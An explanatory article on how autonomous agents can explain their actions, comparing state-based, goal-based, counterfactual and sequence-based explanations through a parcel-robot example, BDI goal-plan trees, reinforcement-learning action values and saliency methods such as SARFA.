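# How autonomous agents explain their actions: state-based, goal-based, counterfactual and sequence-based explanations

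## What an explanation of an agent's action has to answer

An autonomous agent is a robot or computer program that chooses its own actions, one after another, to reach a goal. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars and a large language model that rebooks a flight by calling an airline's software. People who share a building, a road or a job with an agent sometimes want to know why it did what it did. Explainable agency is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to build agents that can explain their actions.

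The answer can take four forms. A state-based explanation cites the circumstances the agent perceived or believed when it acted. A goal-based explanation, sometimes called teleological, gives the action's purpose. A counterfactual explanation shows that the other available actions would have turned out worse by the agent's own measure. A sequence-based explanation states the actions or subgoals that come next.

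### The parcel robot

Suppose that a robot in an office building is carrying a parcel. Its battery is at 30%, and someone walking beside it sees it turn away from the parcel's address and towards its charger. The robot had three options. Charging first takes 14 minutes in all, with a 1% risk of failure. Going directly takes 8 minutes, with a 40% risk. Handing the parcel to a second robot takes 20 minutes and carries no risk. A failure costs 40 minutes, so the expected cost of each option is its duration plus the chance of failure times 40:

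- charging first: 14 + 0.01 × 40 = 14.4 minutes
- going directly: 8 + 0.40 × 40 = 24 minutes
- handing over: 20 + 0 × 40 = 20 minutes

The robot takes the cheapest option. Its companion could still reasonably be puzzled, because going directly would have been quickest six times out of ten.

"Why did you do that?" is ambiguous. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that someone asking it may want to know which features of the situation led to the action, or why the agent passed over other feasible actions. For the parcel robot, the question has at least four readings, each needing a different answer.

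| What the user wants to know | Type of explanation | The robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you see? | State-based | "My battery is at 30%." |
| What is that for? | Goal-based | "I want the parcel to arrive without my breaking down on the way." |
| Why not go straight there? | Counterfactual | "Going straight there would cost 24 minutes on average and handing the parcel over 20, against 14.4 this way." |
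| What now? | Sequence-based | "I will charge, and then I will take the parcel to its address." |

People ask robots about much more than this. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. Questions about details of the task's execution were the most frequent, at 21.4%. Questions about how the robot would cope with difficult situations and how it makes sure its actions are correct had the highest average ratings for importance, while why-questions had the second-lowest. The videos came from public robot demonstrations, which may have contained little that puzzled viewers. People are more likely to ask why when a robot has just turned away from the address.

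### Explaining an action and explaining a prediction

Much of explainable AI developed around systems that make one decision at a time, such as image classifiers, rather than agents. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, traces this focus to a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. When a classifier labels a photo of a tomato "dog", an explanation can point to the parts of the photo that most influenced the label, for instance with a saliency map, an image that marks those parts. *Explainable Agents and Robots*, a review of 62 papers by Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), calls this data-driven explanation and distinguishes it from goal-driven explanation, in which an agent explains its behaviour to a lay user.

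An engineer can apply the first kind of method to an agent. On the parcel robot, it would probably single out the battery reading, which is correct but leaves the companion about as puzzled as before. Baier and colleagues object that such methods leave out how an action contributes to the long-term objective and how the agent expects to handle what follows from it. An action can serve a purpose that is hours away. *Explainable Planning* (2017) describes a planning program for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that supply stays within thermal limits during the evening peak. A ranking of the afternoon's most influential readings would not connect the reversal to the evening peak.

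When an agent acts over time, circumstances can also change between its decision and its action. If the robot finds its charger occupied, it has to drop the plan it announced a minute earlier, and the change needs explaining. Baier and colleagues list this among the field's open questions.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the two problems separately. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied standard methods for scoring input features to an ordinary classification task and to agents whose actions are chosen by a large language model. The methods gave stable feature rankings on the classification task. On the agents' tasks, they showed which general habits were associated with success across many runs, but they did not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. Checking each run's log against a list of behavioural rules did reliably show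 this. The checks also found that agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Another language model did the checking, so the accuracy of these diagnoses depends on its judgement.

The two problems overlap. Baier and colleagues concede that a single prediction is trivially a sequence of length one, and Chaduvula and colleagues think feature scores can be informative for a single step if they are presented with the agent's state and the actions available to it. Explaining a step this way means asking "why this action now?", which is close to the question an explanation of an agent has to answer.

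### How people explain what people do

People already have a vocabulary for explaining each other's actions, so designers of explainable agents did not have to invent one. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviews what the social sciences can offer the field, and considers the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of how people explain actions the most mature and complete.

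Malle starts by distinguishing what people do on purpose from what happens in them. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) illustrates the difference with two sentences: Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, and Anne was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. Both mention the same wish, but only in the first is it a reason, meaning something Anne had in mind and acted on. In the second it is only a cause, and she may not be aware of the connection. *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) provides a test, which is to ask "What for?" The question makes sense when asked about Anne's studying, but not about her nervousness.

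Every reason involves two assumptions, subjectivity and rationality. Subjectivity means that the agent was aware of the reason and acted on it, whether or not it matched the facts. If the robot's gauge is faulty and the battery is nearly full, "my battery is at 30%" is still the robot's reason for turning. Malle and colleagues describe rationality as a piece of practical reasoning in which someone wants an outcome, believes that an action leads to it, and therefore intends the action. The robot wants the parcel to arrive, believes that charging first will get it there, and so intends to charge.

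Malle's coding scheme, a manual for researchers who classify people's explanations, divides reasons into three kinds. Desires are states that events can fulfil, as when Anne waters the plants so that they grow faster. Beliefs can be true or false, as when Anne refuses a salesman's offer because it is too high. Valuings are likes, dislikes and attitudes, which cannot be fulfilled and are not true or false, as when Anne applauds the musicians because she liked how they played.

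Beliefs, desires and valuings correspond closely but not perfectly to the four types of agent explanation. Beliefs give state-based explanations, and desires give goal-based ones. Valuings are closest to counterfactual explanations when designers narrow the term, as they usually do, to a stated preference for one available option over another. None of the three corresponds to sequence-based explanations. Miller treats announcing a next action as stating a near-term intention, a step the agent has adopted toward its goal.

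Malle also allows explanations that give the background of a reason. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" explains a deliberate act, but Kim did not think "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote". Miller classifies "this action cost less" the same way when a planning program gives it as an explanation, since minimising cost is a standing trait of the program, something like its personality. Others count such a preference among the agent's reasons. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the agent weighed the options at the time, as the parcel robot did.

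People readily explain a machine's behavior in terms of mental states. In a 1944 experiment that Miller recounts, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described even these shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked 54 people to explain what a car was doing in 14 traffic scenes and had 382 others judge the explanations. Participants were just as likely to refer to the mental states of a self-driving car as to those of a human driver. Anjomshoae and colleagues warn that users who get no explanation make one up, based on beliefs and goals the agent may not have.

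### The intentional stance

People credit even a cartoon triangle with motives, so their readiness to credit a robot with them is no evidence that the robot has any. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, argued that the vocabulary of motives can still be useful.

Dennett's example is an opponent trying to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, the opponent would trace electrical energy through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program and assume that every part functions as it should, but the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to do this. The opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain information and goals and working out its most rational move. Dennett held that doubts about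 whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires are misplaced, because the predictions are the same whatever one calls the states ascribed to it. The choice of stance is pragmatic and depends on one's role. The opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the machine takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance.

All three apply to the parcel robot. A colleague in the corridor who knows the battery is low can predict the turn from the robot's goal, and a programmer can predict it from the cost calculation. But if the robot veered towards the charger because a wheel had jammed, no belief or goal explains the turn, and an answer that cites one is wrong, however natural it sounds. Dennett acknowledged that predictions from the intentional stance assume a good design in working order, and fail when either assumption is false.

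His argument therefore gives designers a reason to use the language of beliefs and goals without a theory of machine minds. However, it doesn't establish that a robot's explanations of its own actions are faithful. An observer who uses the stance needs only good predictions, whereas a robot that says "I did it because" is making a claim about what produced its action. Whether that claim is faithful depends largely on what the words refer to inside the robot.

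### What the agent has to draw on

In a BDI agent the words refer to data structures. The letters stand for beliefs, desires and intentions, and the programmer writes all of them explicitly: what the agent takes to be true, the goals it has, and the plans to which it has committed itself. A goal-plan tree is a diagram of how such an agent's goals break down into subgoals, alternative plans and actions. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, defines it as follows. The leaves are actions, each with a precondition (what must hold beforehand) and a postcondition (what holds afterwards). Every other node is a goal, and its type fixes what happens to the nodes below it. Under an *all* node the agent does every child in any order, under a *seq* node it does them in sequence, and under a *one* node it picks a single child whose condition holds. Two variants of *one* cover options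 that the agent considers in a fixed order and options that exclude each other. A tree for the parcel robot might look like this:

- Deliver the parcel (*one*)
  - Charge first (*seq*), if the battery is below half: drive to the charger, charge, drive to the address, hand over the parcel
  - Go directly (*seq*), if the route is open: drive to the address, hand over the parcel
  - Use the second robot (*seq*), if it is in reach: drive to the meeting point, pass the parcel on

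Winikoff's procedure for answering "why did you drive to the charger?" takes the reasons from the tree. Desires are the goals above the action. The procedure skips nodes that only offer a choice, because "deliver the parcel" is less informative than "deliver it by charging first". Beliefs are the conditions and preconditions that had to hold, and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. Valuings come from open options that the agent did not take. If all three options were open, and ignoring the preconditions of driving, the answer contains one desire (to charge first), one belief (the battery is below half) and two valuings (charging first over going directly, and over using the second robot).

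The battery appears in that answer only because the programmer wrote it into a condition. If it had affected only the cost estimates, the procedure would have reported the preferences but not the battery.

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) defines automated planning as computing sequences of actions towards a goal. A planner starts from a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, rather than ready-made recipes of this kind, and works out that charging requires being at the charger and that driving there achieves this. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) turns such a description into an argument that the agent should perform an action because its precondition holds in the current state, it leads to a certain next state, and it achieves the goal. The same description thus supports both state-based explanations, which draw on an action's preconditions, and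 goal-based explanations, which draw on its effects. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) likewise includes a diagram of what causes a planner to select an action, with both the conditions the action requires and the goals it would change as causes.

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from trial and error, provides less material for an explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A state is a set of features, here the battery level, the robot's position and whether it holds a parcel. After each action the agent arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate outcome. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If every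 lost minute counts as a reward of −1, with no discount for later minutes, the parcel robot's three action values are −14.4, −24 and −20.

The robot does not calculate these from known risks. In Q-learning, a common method, it corrects its estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, α the learning rate and γ the discount on later rewards. Suppose the robot currently rates turning to the charger at −20, getting there takes 2 minutes, and its best estimate from there on is −12.4. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is −20 + 0.5 × (−2 − 12.4 + 20) = −17.2, and further trials move it towards −14.4. By the end, the robot can act well and report that the alternatives would have been worse. But nobody can tell from the figure of −24 alone that it combines 8 minutes of driving with a 40% chance of losing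 40 more minutes. Nothing in the table corresponds to "I want the parcel to arrive" either. The goal exists only as the source of the rewards, so anyone who wants a goal-based answer from such an agent has to add something.

An LLM agent leaves a lot of text behind. Chaduvula and colleagues write this record as a trajectory, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action, often a call to a software tool, and o is the resulting observation. If a language model drove the parcel robot, the record might show a query to the battery (30%), a query to a route planner (three estimates), a few lines of reasoning and a command to drive to the charger. An explanation can cite any of these entries. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines the problem of choosing among them as ranking the earlier parts of a trajectory by how much they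 contributed to a given behaviour. The lines of reasoning are the agent's own report and can diverge from what drove its behaviour, even though they look like a finished explanation. Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a language model may make up an answer if the module that answers users has no access to the record.

### Answers that mix the types

Real explanations usually combine several types. *Why Bad Coffee?* (2022), an earlier paper by Winikoff and co-authors, uses the example of a visiting academic who can get poor coffee from a kitchen, decent coffee from a colleague's office or good coffee from a shop. Asked why it paid at the shop, the software gives four reasons: it had money (a belief), the shop has the best coffee and quality matters most (a valuing), it needed to pay to get the coffee (a later step), and it wanted coffee from the shop (a desire). The parcel robot could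 likewise say that its battery is at 30%, so it is going to charge and then deliver, because it wants the parcel to arrive and going directly would take longer on average.

In Winikoff's 2026 version of the coffee example, the full explanation of why the agent fetched its own staff card has six parts, though most people would explain the act in half a sentence. Miller's literature review found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and that they select one or two causes to offer as the explanation. An agent has to be similarly selective, and the type of explanation it gives first determines which of the user's questions it answers.

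## Explaining an action by what the agent perceived or believed

The best argument for state-based explanations is that they give the facts as the agent has them, which someone nearby can check. When the parcel robot says "my battery is at 30%", its companion can look at the charge light on the robot's back. If the light shows a nearly full battery, the gauge is faulty and the robot is about to waste a trip. "I want the parcel to arrive" would have sounded just as sensible with a broken gauge, and so would the comparison of costs, because the robot calculated the costs from the same bad reading.

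State-based explanations also identify something a person could change. An office manager who hears every afternoon that the robot's battery is low can plug it in over lunch, whereas knowing the robot's goal gives the manager nothing to adjust. The explanation leaves out how much charge would have been enough. To provide that, the robot would need an altered-state counterfactual, a statement of how the circumstances would have had to differ for it to act differently.

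*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) cites earlier work in which information about the context and the robot's recent actions improved people's understanding, especially when they were helping a robot recover from a failure.

### When preconditions explain more than goals

Psychologists have compared goals with circumstances as explanations of what people do. The circumstances they study are mostly preconditions, such as having enough money. Goals usually explain everyday actions better. For example, "she wanted lunch" explains a trip to the canteen better than "the canteen was open".

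The order can change when the action is hard. In *Constraints on equifinality*, McClure and colleagues (2001) asked participants how well goals and preconditions explained moderate and extreme desirable outcomes. Goals were better explanations of the moderate outcomes, but preconditions did as well or better for the extreme ones. Participants saw the extreme outcomes as harder to control, and their perception of control predicted how well they thought a goal explained an outcome. Plenty of people would like to own an island, so wanting one doesn't explain why a particular person bought one.

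How hard an action is depends on who performs it. In *When people explain difficult actions, is the causal question how or why?* (McClure, Hilton and colleagues, 2001), participants considered actions that take substantial resources, performed by people described as rich, poor or neither. Rich people's actions drew more "why" questions and more explanations that cited goals, while poor people's actions drew more "how" questions and more explanations that cited preconditions.

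The companion expected the robot to go straight to the address, and the battery reading explains why it didn't, since a low battery is an obstacle to that trip. So these results don't necessarily favour a goal-based answer, even though driving to a charger is easy for a robot. The actors in these experiments were people, so applying the results to robots is an extrapolation, although people do explain the behaviour of machines in much the same terms.

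Observers also draw different conclusions from an agent's belief about a precondition than from the precondition itself. *Distinguishing the effects of beliefs and preconditions* (Boonzaier, McClure and Sutton, 2005) described actors whose beliefs about their own abilities sometimes contradicted what they could do. The beliefs influenced which goals observers attributed to the actors, while observers' predictions of success depended mainly on the actual preconditions. Similarly, a companion who hears the robot say "my battery is at 30%" but can see that the battery is nearly full can understand why the robot turned, and can also tell that going directly would probably have worked.

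### Extracting beliefs from a goal-plan tree

In a BDI agent, the relevant beliefs are already written into the goal-plan tree. Winikoff's procedure collects three kinds:

- preconditions of the action in question and of every action the agent took before it
- conditions attached to the action itself or to the goals above it, which had to hold for the agent to take that branch
- failed conditions, which closed off other branches at a point where the agent had a choice

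The first two explain why the agent could do what it did, and the third helps explain why it chose to.

To see how this works, suppose that the parcel robot has charged, driven to the address and handed over the parcel, and that the second robot was out of reach all along. The programmer has given the four actions these conditions:

| Action | Must hold beforehand | Holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
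| Drive to the charger | The way to the charger is clear | The robot is at the charger |
| Charge | The robot is at the charger; the charger is free | The battery is full |
| Drive to the address | The route is open | The robot is at the address |
| Hand over the parcel | The robot is at the address; it is holding the parcel | The parcel is delivered |

Someone now asks the robot why it handed over the parcel. The four actions have six preconditions in total. Two of these, being at the charger and being at the address, held only because the robot had driven there. Citing them would just lead the person to ask why the robot was there, so the procedure removes any precondition that the agent achieved through its own earlier action. In Winikoff's coffee example, an agent that buys coffee at a shop doesn't mention being at the shop, because it went there to buy coffee.

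The filter has a formal definition. For an action A, it keeps

pre(A) \ {c : c is a postcondition of some action N that the agent performed and that necessarily comes before A}

where the backslash means "except for". "Necessarily" means that a *seq* node somewhere above the two actions puts N first. If the programmer had put the robot's steps under an *all* node, which allows any order, "I was at the charger" would have stayed in the answer even though the robot had driven there itself.

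Four preconditions remain: the way to the charger was clear, the charger was free, the route was open and the robot was holding the parcel. The answer also includes that the battery was below half, which comes from the condition on the branch, and that the second robot was out of reach, which comes from the failed condition. The battery is now full, so the answer needs the past tense, and Winikoff's definition attaches a time to each item for this purpose.

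The type of choice determines which failed conditions the explanation includes. At an ordinary *one* node, the procedure reports every option whose condition is known to have failed. If the agent considers its options in a fixed order, the procedure reports only those before the chosen one, since the agent never got to the rest. If the options are mutually exclusive, it reports none, because the condition that held implies that the others did not.

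Citing a failed condition can also mislead, because it shows that an option was unavailable but not that the agent would have chosen it. "The second robot was out of reach" suggests that the robot would otherwise have handed over the parcel. But it would have charged first anyway, because it estimated that doing so was better than handing the parcel over.

### Choosing the circumstances that matter

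The robot can now give six true facts about handing over a parcel, but only the battery explains anything surprising about the trip. Winikoff tested an explanation with the same problem. In one scenario, a search-and-rescue drone with a low battery has accepted a request to guide a responder, but moves towards a charging station. The full explanation lists the low battery, the goal of supporting the rescue, the fact that the drone is not at the charging station and the absence of new requests. Participants who read it were less confident that the drone had done the right thing than those who got no explanation. The explanation included a goal as well as beliefs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of listing circumstances. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations reduce people's confidence.

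Shortening the list can remove the fact the reader needs. Winikoff also tested a version that explained only why the drone moved instead of charging on the spot. It cited only that the drone was not at the charging station. This is correct, but it leaves out the battery, which anyone wondering why the drone wasn't guiding the responder needed to hear about.

Wang and colleagues select circumstances differently. In their example, a user asks a kitchen robot to put used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table with the cups, but it drives to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door with its hands full. The useful explanation is that the door is closed and the robot is going to open it. A full list of the robot's beliefs about the kitchen would also include the closed door, but the user would have to pick it out from the rest.

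In their model, a plan has a trigger, a context condition (what the robot must believe in order to adopt the plan) and a body, which is a sequence of actions and smaller plans. Opening the dishwasher is a small plan within the larger plan of storing a cup. To explain an action, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Collect the context conditions of the current plan and of all the larger plans that contain it. These are the key contextual factors.
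2. Starting from the action in question, go through the rest of the current plan until an action changes one of those conditions.
3. Return the conditions, together with the actions up to and including the one that makes the change.

For the parcel robot's turn, the first step finds one condition, that the battery is below half. Driving to the charger has no listed effect on the battery, but the next action, charging, does. The explanation is therefore "my battery is below half, so I am driving to the charger to charge". It leaves out the clear corridor, the free charger and the absent second robot. It is partly a sequence-based explanation because it includes the robot's next action.

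The published formula differs from the description in the paper's text, and only the description gives the useful answer. The formula collects conditions from the larger plans but not from the current one. Charging first is the robot's top-level plan, so the formula would produce no conditions and return the whole remaining sequence of actions.

Even that version is less selective than its name suggests, because it returns every condition it has collected, including those that no action changes. A plan nested five levels deep could still produce a long answer. The algorithm also returns the same conditions for every action in a plan, so if someone asked why the robot was now driving to the address, it would cite a low battery even though the robot had already charged it.

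A second algorithm reduces unneeded explanations by deciding when to explain. It keeps a list of the actions a user expects after each action, triggers an explanation when the next action isn't on the list, and then adds that action. If the list starts empty, the robot explains everything once and then stops explaining. A designer can also fill the list in advance, or keep one for each user, since the person who ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is heading for the kitchen and a flatmate may not. Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms on a simulated household robot and based the design on a survey in which people rated key factors as more useful than longer lists of beliefs.

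### Saliency maps for agents

A learned agent usually has no written conditions to collect, but an engineer can find out which parts of its input affect its choice by changing them one at a time. Many saliency maps work this way. For a chess program, the procedure removes one piece from the board, has the program evaluate the possible moves again, and compares the new values with the old. It repeats this for every piece and colours the squares according to the size of the change. For a video game, it blurs a small patch of the screen instead.

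The difficult part is deciding which change to measure. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) discusses a position in which the chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop and traps the opponent's rook and queen. The move works because a knight protects the bishop. Removing White's queen makes White's position much worse whatever White plays, so two earlier methods, which measure the total change in value, mark that queen as important even though it has nothing to do with why the move works.

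Their own method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), measures two things. The first is how much the change affects the chosen action compared with the others. If â is the chosen action, s the original state and s′ the altered one, the method converts the action values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The sum covers only actions possible in both states, since removing a chess piece can make some moves illegal. If a change shifts every action value by about the same amount, as removing the white queen does, the shares barely change and Δp is near zero.

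The second measurement is how much the change reshuffles the other actions among themselves. SARFA calculates shares again without the chosen action and compares them before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It then combines the two measurements:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

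S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so a feature scores highly only if both are high. In the bishop example, removing one of Black's pawns makes a different bishop move more attractive, so the second measurement keeps that pawn's score low.

The parcel robot illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. Suppose the parcel's weight adds 3 minutes to every option. Suppose also that with a full battery, going directly would carry only a 1% risk and take 8.4 minutes, while the times for the other two options would stay the same.

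| Change to the input | Charging first | Going directly | Handing over | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.4 | −24 | −20 | – | – | – |
| No extra weight | −11.4 | −21 | −17 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full battery | −14.4 | −8.4 | −20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

One of the earlier methods uses only the change in the chosen action's value. It would highlight the weight, which changes that value by 3, and give the battery a score of zero, because a full battery doesn't change the value of charging first. SARFA correctly scores the battery above the weight, but gives it only 0.33, even though a full battery would have reversed the decision. The battery matters because it makes *going directly* risky, and SARFA lowers a feature's score when the feature changes how the alternatives compare with each other. Its maps are therefore better at showing what supports an action than what ruled out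 another. Someone who asks "why not the other bishop move?" would want the map to highlight the pawn.

A score also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the robot counted its losses in hours instead of minutes, the battery's score would fall from 0.33 to 0.06. Scores are therefore useful only for comparing features within one agent's map.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 fairly strong chess players 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map and some without. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with a SARFA map, and they were about ten seconds faster with the SARFA map. With maps from the two earlier methods, they solved only 41% and 25%, so a map that highlights irrelevant pieces can be worse than none. In a separate test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's maps matched their markings better than the earlier methods' maps did, and better than maps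 based on either of SARFA's two measurements alone, so the penalty that hurts the battery seems useful in chess. Agreement with experts shows that a map makes sense to chess players, but it is weaker evidence about how Stockfish arrived at the move.

Even a perfect map would be an incomplete explanation. A player who sees the knight highlighted doesn't learn that it protects the bishop, and the companion who sees the battery highlighted doesn't learn whether the robot turned because the charge was low or high.

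### Summarising a policy as conditions

A rule such as "if the battery is below 45%, charge first" gives both the direction of the battery's effect and the threshold, so the office manager knows how much charge the robot needs. There are two ways to get such rules from a learned agent. In a survey of more than 250 papers, Saulières found 22 that make the agent learn its policy as a set of rules or a decision tree from the start, and 19 that let the agent learn any kind of policy and then train a second, readable model to imitate it.

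A simple way to build the imitation is to record what the agent does in thousands of situations and fit a decision tree to the record. Each branching point tests one feature, and each path ends in an action. The list of conditions along the path for the current situation serves as the explanation of the action.

For the parcel robot, the threshold should depend on the expected time of each option. Going directly takes 8 minutes plus 40 times the risk of failure, and charging first takes 14.4 minutes, so the two are equal when the risk is 16%. If the risk on this route reaches 16% at a charge of 45%, the tree should split at 45%. The same charge would be enough for a shorter route, so an accurate tree also has to test the distance. Each added test like this makes the rules more accurate but harder to read.

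If the agent learned the rules directly, they are its policy, and an explanation that cites them describes what the agent computed. Rules learned by imitating the agent may predict its actions without matching what it computed. Suppose that the robot always starts the day fully charged and runs low by mid-afternoon. A tree that tests the time of day might predict its behaviour almost as well as one that tests the battery, and the explanation would be "I am charging because it is after three o'clock". If someone charged the robot at lunchtime, it would not need to charge at three, and the tree's prediction would be wrong.

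### Circumstances without a goal

All of these methods produce facts about the situation, but a fact explains an action only to someone who can see how it relates to the agent's goal. A battery at 30% is a reason to charge if the robot mustn't break down on the way, but the same reading might be a reason to hurry if the robot were carrying urgently needed medicine and an 8-minute trip were worth the risk.

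The companion in the corridor can probably infer the goal from the parcel the robot is holding. A visitor who has never seen the robot before may not be able to, and is likely to guess, since Boonzaier and colleagues found that people use an actor's beliefs to infer what the actor is trying to do. The visitor could easily conclude from "my battery is at 30%" that the robot has given up on the parcel for now and is looking after itself.

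## Explaining an action by the goal it serves

A visitor who hears "I'm charging so that I can deliver this parcel" won't conclude that the robot has given up on the parcel. The visitor can also predict what the robot will do if its plan fails. If the charger is broken, for example, the robot will look for another way to deliver the parcel, which the visitor couldn't infer from "my battery is at 30%".

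### Goals as robust causes

The main argument for goal-based explanations is that a goal is a robust cause, meaning it would have led to the same outcome even if the circumstances had been different. In an example from Gyevnar and colleagues, someone who intends to drive home would still get there if the usual road were closed, because they would take another one.

Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, quotes an illustration by William James in which iron filings move straight towards a magnet and Romeo moves straight towards Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they press against it and stay there, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs over it. Psychologists call this equifinality, meaning that the same end can be reached by different means. Romeo might also reach Juliet by tripping and falling into her, but a slightly different stumble would have missed. Lombrozo argues that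 people look for causes that would still hold in other situations, because those causes help them predict and control what happens next.

Lombrozo's experiments show that goals change how people judge causes. In one story, Alice's juggling ball hits the "on" button of a stereo. Bob is about to pull out the plug, but Carol steps on the cord and the music starts. The music depended on both women, but only Alice's ball touched the stereo. Participants rated the women about equally as causes of the music when both had acted on purpose, but rated Alice higher when both had acted by accident. People apparently care less about the physical route to an outcome when it was someone's goal. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, which replaced the people with parts of artifacts and organisms that had a function. Robots might fall somewhere between people and these parts. The experiments measured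 judgements of causation, so they don't show that hearing a goal improves anyone's predictions.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, uses a thought experiment to argue for predicting actions from their goals. A woman learns by phone that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to buy wine on the way. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate every turn and every touch of the brakes. The listener can skip those calculations because the caller will deal with whatever traffic there is.

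The argument only works for agents that can change how they pursue a goal. The parcel robot can, because it has three ways to deliver. A robot with a single plan, which stops when its charger is occupied, would be more like the iron filings. People who knew its goal would wrongly expect it to find a way around the problem.

### Finding the goal in a goal-plan tree

In symbols, Winikoff's rule for finding a BDI agent's desires is:

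desires(X) = {N : N is above X in the tree, and N is not a *one* node or a variant of *one*}

Skipping the choice nodes loses nothing in the coffee example, because an agent that says it fetched its staff card to get kitchen coffee has already made clear that it wants coffee. But this depends on how the programmer named the nodes. The parcel robot's branch is called "charge first", and the node above it, "deliver the parcel", is a choice, so the explanation skips it. If the robot uses these names unchanged, it will answer "I want to charge first", which its companion can already see. Renaming the branch "deliver the parcel after charging" would restore the purpose to the explanation.

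A tree with more levels gives more than one goal. Suppose the programmer also groups the steps of this branch under two subgoals:

- Deliver the parcel (*one*)
  - Deliver the parcel after charging (*seq*)
    - Have enough charge for the trip (*seq*): drive to the charger, charge
    - Complete the trip (*seq*): drive to the address, hand over the parcel

The procedure now returns two desires for the turn, to have enough charge for the trip and to deliver the parcel after charging. Both are correct, but they support different predictions. Someone who knows only that the robot wants enough charge would expect it to try a second charger if the first were occupied, and to be stuck if every charger in the building failed. Someone who knows that it wants to deliver the parcel would expect it to try something else if the chargers failed, and it would in fact hand the parcel to the second robot.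 The higher goal still predicts the robot's behavior under more changes, but it is further from the action and doesn't explain how driving away from the address could help.

Which level is more useful depends on what the listener already knows. The companion can see the parcel and needs to hear about the charge, while the visitor may need to hear about both. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao et al., 2024) describes a cook who explains a pot on the hob with a chain of goals: the cook is making carbonara, which requires cooked pasta, which requires boiling water. Someone who knows the recipe needs less of the chain than someone who has never cooked. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini et al., 2026) presents a framework that generates explanations at several levels of abstraction because developers,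 designers and end users have different needs.

Dennett observes that citing a basic desire, such as comfort or survival, usually ends a series of "why?" questions, because nobody needs a further reason for wanting to be comfortable. For a robot, the series ends at the task it was given, such as delivering a parcel, and it is up to the sender to explain why the parcel should be delivered.

### What can stand in for a goal in a learned agent

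A reinforcement learning agent has no such tree, but it could use its reward function to explain its actions instead. The parcel robot loses one point per minute, so it could say that it turned "to lose as few minutes as possible". This explanation is accurate, but it applies to everything the robot does.

The reward function can also leave out purposes that people would naturally mention. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to play Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup. The agents scored only when they delivered a soup, but some also learned to put onions in the pot. "To get the soup started" is a good explanation of that action, but the reward function doesn't include that purpose.

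Another substitute is the probability that an action will lead to the goal. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022), robots answered, for example, that moving right had an 89.7% chance of reaching the table. The paper describes three ways to calculate this probability.

1. **From memory.** The robot stores its steps and divides the number that belonged to successful attempts by the total. If it has turned to the charger 200 times in this situation, and 198 of those trips succeeded, the probability is 99%.
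2. **By learning.** The robot keeps a second table alongside its action values and updates it after each step:

   P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α (φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a))

   This resembles the Q-learning rule, but a success signal φ takes the place of the reward, and a′ is the next action the robot actually takes. If the current estimate is 0.80, the estimate for the next step is 0.99 and α is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.895.
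3. **From the action values.** The robot needs no extra memory and converts each action value directly:

   P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q(s, a) / R) + 1

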